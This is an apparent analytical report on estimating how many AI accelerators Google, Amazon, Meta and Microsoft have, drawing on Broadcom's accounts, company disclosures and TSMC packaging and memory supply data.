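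Outside reports of TPU prices mostly agree with Epoch AI's estimates. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, against Epoch AI's medians of $2,700, $6,000 and $4,100. But the same firm put the v7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI estimates $12,000, in line with a report by *The Information* and close to another analyst's $13,000. If the $8,000 figure were right, the same spending would have bought 50 percent more v7s. This would change the chip count little for most of 2025, because the v7 entered production only in the second half of the year, but considerably for 2026.

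It is also not entirely clear who pays for the memory. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory and passes on the cost, so it includes that memory in its price for each TPU. Tan told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom had secured enough high-bandwidth memory for 2026 and 2027, which fits that assumption. But Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers, though this may refer only to the ordinary memory in servers. If Google did buy the high-bandwidth memory itself, it would pay Broadcom less for each TPU, and the same revenue would represent more chips.

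### How the product mix changes the count

Google has bought two kinds of TPU in parallel. The v5e and its successor, the v6e, are smaller chips suited to running models, while the v5p and v7 are larger chips with more memory, designed for training. Google's specifications list 918 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the v5p, 1,836 trillion for the v6e and 4,614 trillion for the v7. The H100e values below are these figures divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Each row is calculated as if Google spent the whole $12 billion on one version.

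| Version | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

The same money buys three times as much computing power in v6e chips as in v5p chips. The v5p looks like a poor purchase partly because H100e, the measure of computing power used here, ignores memory, and the v5p has much more memory than the v6e. The v6e and v7 give similar amounts of computing power per dollar, but replacing v6e chips with v7 chips cuts the number of chips by about two-thirds.

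Google bought a mixture of TPU versions. If 25 percent of its 2025 spending went on the v5p, 60 percent on the v6e and 15 percent on the v7, it would have received 2.4 million chips with 2.2 million H100e of computing power. If the v5p's share were 40 percent and the v6e's 45 percent, it would have received 6 percent fewer chips and 12 percent less computing power. Both cases are equally consistent with Broadcom's accounts.

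Epoch AI infers the mix of TPU versions mainly from timing. It believes TPU production switches quickly from one version to the next, whereas Nvidia makes old and new generations side by side for several quarters. For example, the v6e replaced the v5e around the end of 2024 with little overlap. Google's announcements help date these switches, although production often starts earlier. Broadcom was already making the v5e in meaningful numbers several months before Google offered a preview to cloud customers in August 2023. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with analysts and TPU specialists to estimate each version's share within a quarter, and it warns that the actual mix could differ substantially.

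### The revision of January 2026

Those conversations led Epoch AI to revise its estimates of the product mix and Broadcom's margins. According to its *Changelog*, the revision on January 29, 2026 raised the estimated total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, but raised the estimated number of chips by only 5 percent and their total cost by 3 percent.

The main reason was that Epoch AI now assumed a faster switch to newer chips, with v5e production ending by the close of 2024 and the v6e dominant by early 2025. A v6e costs about 1.5 times as much as a v5e but has 4.7 times the computing power. Moving $1 billion of spending from the v5e to the v6e therefore lowers the chip count by about 126,000 but raises total computing power by 152,000 H100e.

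That change alone would have reduced the number of chips, but other changes increased it. Epoch AI lowered the top of its margin range for 2024 onward from 70 to 65 percent, which implies lower prices and more chips for the same money. If the middle of the range fell from 60 to 57.5 percent, the count would rise by about 6 percent. Epoch AI also moved the start of v5e production earlier, and the v5e was cheaper than the v4 it replaced.

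Checking the compute estimate would require Google to disclose how many of each TPU version it had bought, or at least which versions made up most of its fleet. A disclosure of total TPU shipments would not have revealed the original error, because the old and new chip counts were so close.

### What changed in 2026

A fixed estimate of custom chips' share of Broadcom's AI revenue no longer works. In the quarter to May 2026, networking made up almost 40 percent of that revenue, so custom chips made up about 60 percent. Tan said networking's share was unusually high and that he expected it to normally be closer to 30 percent. Millward reports that custom chips rose to 73 percent in the next quarter. The last column shows what an estimator would have calculated by continuing to use 65 percent.

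| Quarter to | AI revenue | Custom chips' share | Custom chip revenue | At a fixed 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2026 | $10.8 billion | About 60% | $6.5 billion | $7.0 billion |
| August 2, 2026 | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion | $10.9 billion |

Under the fixed share, estimated custom chip revenue would have grown 55 percent between the two quarters instead of 88 percent. Broadcom's executives gave the actual split on their calls, but the company left it out of the September press release and could stop providing it.

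Prices have also changed. Dividing the August quarter's $12.2 billion in revenue by the v7's price of $12,000 gives about a million chips. Josh You's estimate of 800,000 TPUs implies an average price of up to $15,000, depending on how much of the revenue came from other custom chips. Broadcom began production shipments of a new version, the TPU v8i, during that quarter. In June, Tan told analysts that prices would rise "very dramatically" as custom chips combined more dies and memory. Estimators therefore need a new cost model for each generation before they have much evidence about what customers pay.

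The list of customers is longer too. On the June call that MarketBeat transcribed, Tan described plans for six.

| Customer | Plans as of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Long-term agreement covering several generations of TPUs and networking |
| Anthropic | Over 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, another 5 gigawatts from 2027 |
| OpenAI | Production of its own chip from late 2026, 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 |
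| Meta | 3 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2028, with a new order arriving from late 2027 |
| Two unnamed companies | Shipments from late 2026, $6 billion of orders so far |

OpenAI's chip, called Jalapeno, began shipping earlier than this, in the quarter to August. TPUs probably still made up most of Broadcom's custom chip revenue then, since the other new programs were small or had not started. But chips for customers other than Google will become a larger share. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would be about 13 percent of the 10 gigawatts that Broadcom plans to ship in 2027. An estimator who counted all 10 gigawatts as TPUs would overstate TPU capacity by about 15 percent, even before allowing for Meta and the unnamed customers.

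Broadcom's filings give little information about how much each customer buys. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing for the three months to May, attributes 42 percent of total revenue to one distributor. That is about $9.3 billion, well above the $6.5 billion that all custom chips brought in, so the distributor must also handle other products. Broadcom says its five largest end customers together account for about 45 percent of revenue, but it does not name them or give their individual shares. The regional figures do not show where the chips are used either. Broadcom assigns revenue to regions mainly by where it ships products, and most product revenue falls under Asia Pacific because many products go to manufacturers there rather than to the data centers that will use them.

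### TPUs that Google does not own

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can rent TPUs from Google's cloud division, and those chips still belong to Google. It also obtains TPUs through Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that in December 2025 Tan identified Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order and disclosed a further $11 billion order. By March, Tan expected Anthropic to buy 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and more than 3 gigawatts in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

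Anthropic's purchases are large enough to change estimates of who has the most compute. Broadcom's AI revenue for its 2026 fiscal year should be about $57 billion if the final quarter matched its forecast. Anthropic's two orders equal more than a third of that, although some deliveries may fall in the following year. An estimator who assigns Anthropic's chips to Google still gets the same world total, but credits Google with compute that belongs to Anthropic. If a quarter of the TPUs shipped in the three months to August were for Anthropic, counting every TPU as Google's would assign about 500,000 H100e to the wrong company.

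Anthropic may not own the chips either. In June Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over agreements to buy racks of custom AI chips and lease them to a customer. Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The filing does not name the customer, but Millward reports that Broadcom closed a $35 billion financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that month for Anthropic's first gigawatt. If Anthropic is the customer, an investment vehicle would own the chips that Google designed and Anthropic uses.

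If Broadcom sold complete racks, an estimate based on its revenue would overstate the number of TPUs, just as server sales can inflate the count for Nvidia. In the same filing, Broadcom says its products include "in some cases, racks." But on the June call, Tan answered a question about this with "No rack. It's all chips." Both statements can be true if Broadcom arranges rack purchases for customers but records revenue only for its own components, or if its rack sales are very small.

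An estimator who mistook all the financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt for chip revenue could count around twice as many chips as Anthropic received. The financing was $35 billion, some of which may have covered costs besides hardware, while analysts have put Broadcom's revenue at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Tan's answer makes this mistake unlikely for now, but the formula would have to change if Broadcom changed what it sells.

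### The second TPU partner

Google has brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, as a second partner for TPUs. Asked in June about Broadcom's share of Google's business, Tan said the long-term agreement committed Google to spending a very substantial amount. He also expected "some diversity of sources" as Google's needs grew.

TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek are missing from Broadcom's revenue. If they made up a tenth of all TPUs, an otherwise perfect estimate from Broadcom's accounts would be 10 percent too low. Broadcom's revenue could keep rising while its share of TPUs fell, so the shortfall would not be obvious from the accounts.

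Estimators can apply the same method to MediaTek, but they can't assume the same price. If a TPU cost $5,000 to make and MediaTek accepted a 40 percent margin, Google would pay about $8,300 for it, and $1 billion of revenue would represent 120,000 chips. At Broadcom's estimated 60 percent margin, the same revenue would represent only 80,000. The difference would be even greater if Google paid TSMC or the memory makers directly and MediaTek received only a design fee. A count based on TSMC's production could include both partners' TPUs without needing either company's margin.

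### Counting in gigawatts

Broadcom now describes many of its contracts by the power the chips will use. Analysts convert this into expected revenue at about $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would bring Broadcom $20 billion to $26 billion. Dividing Broadcom's revenue by the same rate gives an estimate of the electrical capacity of the chips it has sold.

The conversion rate from dollars to gigawatts is uncertain. On the June call, a TD Cowen analyst pointed out that 10 gigawatts in 2027 implied far more than the roughly $100 billion Broadcom was forecasting. In September Broadcom raised its forecast for that fiscal year to $115 billion, SiliconANGLE reports, which is still only $11.5 billion per gigawatt. Tan also said, in a discussion of 30 gigawatts of planned capacity, that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, which works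 out to $11.7 billion per gigawatt.

Timing may explain part of the gap. Broadcom expects to ship more in the second half of 2027 than in the first, and its fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year does, so some of the 10 gigawatts will count toward fiscal 2028 revenue. Tan also cautioned that customers might not deploy all 30 gigawatts within the two years. If the $350 billion pays for less than 30 gigawatts, the revenue per gigawatt is higher than $11.7 billion.

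Early in the June call, Tan described dollars per gigawatt as "relatively stable," because newer chips cost more but also use more power, so fewer fit into each gigawatt. But near the end of the call, he said Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would increase with each generation. If it does, an estimator who keeps using the old rate will count too many gigawatts.

Broadcom's AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to August 2026 represents 0.8 gigawatts at $20 billion per gigawatt, or 1.4 gigawatts at $11.7 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because the revenue includes networking for clusters of other companies' GPUs. Converting gigawatts into chips requires assuming how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A gigawatt powers a million chips at 1 kilowatt per chip, or about 670,000 at 1.5 kilowatts. A company's gigawatt figure may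 also cover either the computing equipment alone or the entire site, including cooling.

Gigawatts are more useful than revenue for forecasts, because Broadcom's customers have announced capacity for years that have no revenue yet. The alternative in the accounts is Broadcom's total of firm customer commitments, which was $164.6 billion in May 2026. Broadcom expected to record about 30 percent of this, or $49 billion, as revenue within a year. But the total includes software contracts and leaves out much of the AI business. Broadcom's AI revenue should reach $38 billion in just the first half of that year, and its forecast for fiscal 2027 implies at least another $38 billion in the second half.

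## What do the statements of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reveal about their own chips?

Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in February 2026, which showed that Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5 million was too high by a factor of 1.8. Amazon has discussed its chips every quarter since, but its later figures mostly combine Trainium with other products. Meta said only that its MTIA fleet has "hundreds of thousands" of chips, and Epoch AI found little public information on Microsoft's Maia.

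### The Trainium2 test

Epoch AI started from two data center sites that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Both belong to what Amazon calls Project Rainier. Using satellite data and Amazon's remarks, Epoch AI estimated that the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled up to Amazon's whole fleet:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

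Epoch AI's methodology now gives these values for the end of 2025:

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | Not given | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | Not given | 60–90% |
| Total Trainium2 | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

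This version gives 1.9 million chips, so the January estimate of 2.5 million must have used somewhat different inputs. If that estimate also started from 1.03 million chips at the two sites, it put the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips at only 41 percent. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million would put their share at 74 percent.

The shares alone could therefore explain the whole error. If the two sites held 85 percent of Anthropic's chips and Anthropic used 87 percent of Amazon's, both just inside the ranges in the table, the combined share would be 74 percent. Epoch AI calls its range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess", but it had some evidence that the share was high. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did. Amazon had also said that its revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150 percent in the third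 quarter of 2025, just after the Rainier sites began to fill up.

The chip count for the two sites may also have been too high. The February announcement, which Insight DIY reprinted, put Project Rainier at "500,000+" Trainium2 chips. Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone, where Epoch AI's estimate was 714,000. Replacing 714,000 with 500,000 lowers the total for both sites to 820,000, which would account for a factor of about 1.3 out of the 1.8. But Amazon had already reported nearly 500,000 chips in October and planned to reach a million by the end of the year, so "500,000+" may have been out of date.

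The shares seem more likely than the count to have caused the error, because the count would have to fall to about 580,000 to explain it on its own. A better count from satellite images would not have corrected the error, because the images can show how large a site is but not how many chips Amazon has elsewhere.

The bank Morgan Stanley did better with a much older forecast. In February 2025 it predicted that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis's production data suggest that output in 2024 was about a quarter of the 2025 level, which brings the total for the two years to just under 1.4 million. One good result doesn't prove that the method is reliable, though, and Morgan Stanley was forecasting production, which comes some time before delivery.

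In March, Epoch AI corrected the estimate of the fleet's computing power down from about 1.7 million H100 equivalents to 0.9 million, because it takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match an H100.

Amazon's next announcement made the old estimate look even less plausible. In April Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips of all kinds in the past 12 months, and that more than half were Trainium. The old estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 would have meant that about 2 million arrived during that year. The two periods do not match exactly, but very few of the chips Amazon received could then have been Nvidia GPUs, which it was also buying in large numbers.

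### What "landed" leaves open

In its February release, Amazon wrote that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On the earnings call that day, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI reasons that Amazon would have said 1.5 million if it had that many, which makes the figure fairly precise.

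The date and the meaning of "landed" are less clear. Amazon published the figure on February 5, apparently as a current total, but Epoch AI wanted the total for December 31. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or 3,500 a day. If "landed" means delivered and deliveries continued at that rate into February, Amazon had only about 1.28 million chips at the end of the year.

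But "fully subscribed" may mean that all 1.4 million chips were running, since customers cannot use chips that have not been installed. In that case, if chips took three months to go from delivery to operation, Amazon had received nearly 1.6 million by the end of December. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggested an error of perhaps 10 percent in either direction.

The statement also covers only one chip model. Epoch AI leaves Trainium3 out of its 2025 figures because Amazon launched it in December and gave no volumes. The evidence suggests that between 200,000 and 1 million of Amazon's older AI chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, were delivered in 2024. Each has about a fifth of an H100's computing power, so together they add only 40,000 to 200,000 H100e.

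### Why the design partners' accounts help less

Marvell and Alchip make little profit on Trainium, unlike Broadcom with the TPU. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon only about $4,000 and writes that Amazon and Annapurna "drive their suppliers hard".

A low margin would not matter much if estimators knew what each partner was paid for. A partner that orders finished chips and resells them would record most of the $4,000 as revenue, while one that only helped with the design might record a few hundred dollars per chip. Revenue of $400 million would represent 100,000 chips at $4,000 each, but a million at $400 each. Estimators would also need to know how Amazon split each generation between the two companies, and how much of each company's revenue came from Trainium rather than from other customers.

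### What each kind of statement fixes

The table lists statements from 2026, roughly from most to least informative. The ranges cover only each company's own chips and depend on assumptions explained below.

| What the company gave | Example | Computing power it allows (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Count of one model | Amazon, February: over 1.4 million Trainium2 | 0.85–1.05 million |
| Count of all AI chips | Amazon, April: over 2.1 million in a year, more than half Trainium | 0.7–1.1 million |
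| Rate of installation | Amazon, October: one AI chip every 14 seconds | 150,000–500,000 per quarter |
| Power | Amazon, April: about 2 gigawatts for OpenAI, up to 5 for Anthropic | 6–18 million, over several years |
| Revenue run rate | Amazon, July: chips business above $25 billion a year | 1.2–4.7 million for every $10 billion from Trainium |
| Growth | Amazon, October: commitments up more than 20-fold | Any amount |
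| Vague count | Meta, March: "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips | 10,000–180,000 |
| Deployment without a number | Microsoft: Maia in use | Probably under 2 million |

The April figure implies that Trainium deliveries for the year were at least about 1.05 million chips, and the total is probably not much higher. Epoch AI's timeline shows about 900,000 Trainium2 chips arriving between April 2025 and early February 2026. Another three months at a similar or somewhat faster pace would bring the total to between 1.1 and 1.3 million.

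That leaves 800,000 to 1 million other AI chips, presumably almost all from Nvidia. But if Amazon accounted for 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, as Epoch AI estimates, it bought only about 400,000 GPUs in a year. Amazon may have counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did. If it did not, Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Nvidia purchases could be much too low.

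In October Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). This works out to 2.25 million chips a year, or about 570,000 a quarter. The pace is only slightly faster than the one chip every 15 seconds implied by the April figure, even though Amazon planned to raise its capital spending from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Some of the extra money went on buildings and more expensive memory, but Amazon was probably also installing more powerful chips.

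Jassy's rate includes Nvidia GPUs. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in December Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division AWS, repeated the plan to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If Amazon added them evenly, at 250,000 a quarter, that would leave about 320,000 Trainium chips each quarter. Deliveries may well be uneven, so the table gives a range of 40 to 70 percent for Trainium's share.

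The mix of Trainium generations matters even more. By Amazon's specifications, a Trainium3 counts as about 1.3 H100e, nearly twice as much as a Trainium2. The range runs from 150,000 H100e, which assumes few Trainium chips, all of them Trainium2, to 500,000, which assumes many, all of them Trainium3. If world deliveries had kept to their recent trend, they would have been about 9 million H100e in that quarter, so Trainium could have been 2 to 6 percent of the total.

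**Power.** Amazon's gigawatt figures are for capacity it has promised, most of which does not exist yet. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts begin to ramp up in 2027, and Anthropic's agreement is for "up to" 5. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the combined 7 gigawatts could run 4.7 to 7 million chips, or 6 to 9 million H100e if they were all Trainium3. Garman said that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, would be twice as power-efficient. If that held for 8-bit arithmetic, the same power could support up to 18 million H100e. By July Amazon was describing these deals simply as "multi-gigawatt" (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

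The revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is less useful than it looks because it depends on rental prices that outsiders mostly do not know.

It also covers several products. In February Amazon gave a combined figure of more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* reports that Jassy called Trainium a "multibillion-dollar" business, and CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* reports that he described Graviton the same way. If "multibillion" means at least $2 billion and the total was close to $10 billion, Trainium brought in between $2 billion and $8 billion.

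Dividing by 1.4 million chips gives $1,400 to $5,700 per chip per year. At those rates, $10 billion of Trainium revenue would correspond to between 1.8 million and 7 million Trainium2 chips, or 1.2 million to 4.7 million H100e. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much of the $25 billion announced in July came from Trainium.

A change in definition can also look like growth. Amazon's run rate went from over $10 billion in February to over $20 billion in April, but the April figure included Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and security in Amazon's servers. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Jassy put the quarter's growth at nearly 40 percent, which implies that the previous quarter's run rate was around $14 billion with Nitro included. Unless February's "over $10 billion" was well below the actual figure, a large part of the apparent doubling came from adding Nitro.

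An estimator can't turn a growth rate into a number of chips without a starting figure. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October call, reports that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had risen more than 20-fold in a year. Commitments can cover many years of future use, so that increase does not mean Amazon had 20 times as many chips, or even twice as many.

**Meta and Microsoft.** Meta's "hundreds of thousands" of chips could mean 200,000 to 900,000. Epoch AI thinks most were MTIA 100 and 200 chips, because Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300, and that each had a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If that fraction was between 5 and 20 percent, the whole fleet was equivalent to 10,000 to 180,000 H100s. Even the top of that range is under 1 percent of the world's stock, so the vagueness has little effect on estimates of the 2025 total.

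Meta's own chips will matter more later. Meta plans to have 3 gigawatts of them by the end of 2028. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be 2 to 3 million chips, and they would be much more powerful than the MTIA 100.

Epoch AI's estimates give only an indirect upper limit for Microsoft's Maia chips. Epoch AI believes that all the chip families it does not track make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. The total stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which leaves at most 2 million for Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several startups combined. Epoch AI describes its research on most of these companies as fairly shallow, so the limit is weak, and the real figure for Maia could be very small.

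### Why companies disclose when they do

Amazon releases most of its figures with its quarterly results, which suggests that they are meant mainly for investors. It gave the 1.4 million figure on the day it announced about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. When Jassy gave the 14-second rate in October, Amazon had just reported spending $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in over the previous 12 months, and its shares were down 7 percent in after-hours trading. He added that customers were "gobbling it up". Giving chip counts alongside such results helps Amazon argue that customers want what it is spending the money on.

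Potential customers probably follow Amazon's statements too. Companies have to adapt their software to run on Trainium, which is easier to justify if the chip seems likely to last. Amazon's announcements name Anthropic and OpenAI as customers, and Jassy has also mentioned Uber. In February he said nearly all of the Trainium3 supply would be committed by the middle of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI could get such details privately, so the public statements are more useful for attracting other customers.

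The evidence that Amazon is trying to put pressure on Nvidia is weaker. Just before giving the Trainium2 count in February, Jassy complained about the cost of AI chips and said the "dominant early leaders" were in no hurry to offer better value. A large fleet of its own chips does give Amazon an alternative when it negotiates. But Amazon also advertises how much it buys from Nvidia. In the December keynote, Garman boasted of "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and said Amazon planned to deploy 2 million more Nvidia chips. Haranas's account gives performance figures for Trainium4 but no deployment number. A company mainly concerned with bargaining would have little reason to publicize how many more Nvidia chips it plans to deploy.

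Companies choose which figures to release, and they are more likely to release impressive ones. Jassy, for example, called Trainium2 Amazon's fastest-ramping chip ever. But a company that doesn't publish its chip numbers may still have many chips. Google has the largest custom fleet and does not disclose how many TPUs it buys.

Amazon may be disclosing more about its chips because it plans to sell them to outsiders. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS in December 2025, into a separate organization with its own profit and loss account. Amazon published a combined run rate for Trainium and Graviton in February 2026 and gave new figures for the chips business in April and July. On the July call, Jassy said there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centers that Amazon does not run (Chen, 2026,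 *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). By October, Amazon planned to do so in late 2027.

The timing is consistent with the prospect of outside sales making Amazon say more, but Amazon's spending and its need to reassure investors were also rising over the same months. The extra information has mostly been about revenue. The chip counts became less specific as the sales plans became firmer. February's figure was for a single chip model, April's was for all AI chips with a rough split, and October's was a rate with no split.

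Selling the chips to other companies could change this. If Amazon reported revenue from Trainium sales separately, estimators could divide it by a price per chip, as they do for Nvidia. Buyers might also disclose what they had bought. But Amazon does not have to publish separate accounts for Annapurna, and it could continue to report Trainium together with Graviton and Nitro. Even a clear sales figure would leave out the chips Amazon keeps for its own data centers, and it currently keeps all of them.

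## What can foundry, packaging and memory data show?

Nearly every large AI accelerator designed outside China, custom or merchant, depends on TSMC for its dies and packaging and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) estimates that TSMC makes close to 99 percent of the custom server chips for the ten largest buyers. Factory output therefore limits how many chips can be made, including those their owners never mention. But TSMC does not publish its output by customer, so estimates for each designer depend on analysts and unnamed sources.

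### From packaging wafers to chips

CoWoS packaging is a better basis for counting AI chips than processor wafers, because AI chips use most CoWoS capacity. In CoWoS, TSMC mounts a chip's dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of wiring called an interposer. It makes interposers on 300-millimeter wafers, so analysts measure capacity in wafers per month.

chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

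The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. A Blackwell GPU package holds eight memory stacks and two dies of close to 850 square millimeters each, about the largest that chipmakers can print. Epoch AI assumes that each stack measures 11 by 11 millimeters. Together these parts cover about 2,700 square millimeters, and roughly 16 such packages fit on a wafer.

The example below covers the last quarter of 2025 and assumes, for simplicity, that Nvidia used all its packaging for Blackwell. It also assumes a 90 percent yield, slightly below the 95 to 99 percent that Epoch AI uses for the simpler type of CoWoS in TPUs and Trainium.

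| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC packages 65,000 wafers a month | 195,000 wafers | Analysts' reports |
| Nvidia gets 59 percent | 115,000 wafers | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| Each wafer holds 16 packages | 1.84 million packages | Size of the package |
| 90 percent work | 1.66 million GPUs | Assumed |
| Delivery takes eight more weeks | 0.55 million that quarter, 1.11 million the next | Epoch AI's estimate |

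Nvidia's revenue suggests fewer GPUs, about 1.2 million in that quarter and 1.36 million in the three months to April 2026. Some of the difference may be unsold stock, since at the end of January Nvidia held finished products that had cost $8.8 billion to make. The packaging estimate is also rough. It would be 1.45 million GPUs with 14 packages per wafer and 1.86 million with 18.

Packaging data also include chips that Nvidia made but could not sell. Epoch AI estimates that US export rules left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A count based on revenue leaves these chips out unless Nvidia later sells them.

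The same calculation works for custom chips, but a wafer can yield very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 25 Trainium2 packages fit on a wafer, which would provide about 16 H100e, while a wafer of Blackwells would provide about 36 H100e. Even a perfect wafer count would therefore leave total computing power uncertain without data on the mix of chips.

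### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI runs this calculation in reverse to produce its chip components data. It starts with its existing estimates of how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or received. It then works out how many wafers and how much memory those chips needed, adjusts for manufacturing delays and unsold stock, and divides the results by its estimates of world supply. The data cover each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

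| Designer | Share of advanced logic wafers, 2025 | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.4% | 58.5% | 69% |
| Google | Under 3% | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | Under 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | Under 3% | About 7% | 6% |
| All four | About 10% | About 87% | About 90% |

Advanced logic wafers are those made with TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer processes and their equivalents elsewhere. Their supply doesn't set a useful upper limit on the number of AI chips, because most of them go into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

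Packaging was the tightest limit at first. The four designers used an estimated 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to chips that need more memory and to US export controls, which cut China's purchases. An estimate of chip output in late 2025 should therefore use memory as the main limit.

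These shares come from Epoch AI's chip counts, so they can only show whether the chips would fit within the available supply and cannot confirm the counts. Google's and Amazon's shares are probably a little low, because Epoch AI cannot estimate the parts and unfinished chips held for them.

Such a limit can miss a large error. Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate mistakenly had roughly 900,000 too many chips arriving in 2025. At 25 packages per wafer, those extra chips would have needed fewer than 40,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI could not assign 13 percent of capacity, about 84,000 wafers, to any of the four designers, so the extra chips would have fitted easily within that unassigned capacity. Estimated use would have exceeded capacity only in the first quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate for that quarter is fragile.

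### Which figures come from the companies

| Component | What the companies disclose | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's revenue from each process, every quarter | Wafer prices, TSMC's share of world supply |
| CoWoS | Comments on how tight supply is | Capacity, each customer's allocation |
| HBM | Micron's figures for market size, some revenue figures from Micron and SK Hynix | Each supplier's market share, prices, each designer's purchases |

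The estimate of logic wafers has the best support. TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue was about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, about 4 percent fewer. The gap was wider earlier in the year, at 6 to 13 percent.

CoWoS capacity is less certain. On TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, managers declined to give figures for their 2026 CoWoS plans or AI's share of revenue, according to VectorShift's summary. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described capacity only as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

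Epoch AI instead takes year-end packaging capacity from industry reports and assumes steady growth in between. The reported capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the forecast for the end of 2026 was 90,000 to 110,000. By September 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gave 130,000 for the end of 2026. Using that figure instead of the earlier forecast's midpoint of 100,000 would raise the limit on chip production by 30 percent. The packaging limit is therefore much more certain for past years than for the current one.

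Forecasts for later years are even weaker. Chen's (2026) *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* attributes its headline figure to "market chatter". AsiaAI.FYI forecasts 260,000 wafers a month by 2028.

Micron put the world market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI has more confidence in these annual totals than in its quarterly figures, which it calculates by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by Counterpoint's estimate of that supplier's market share.

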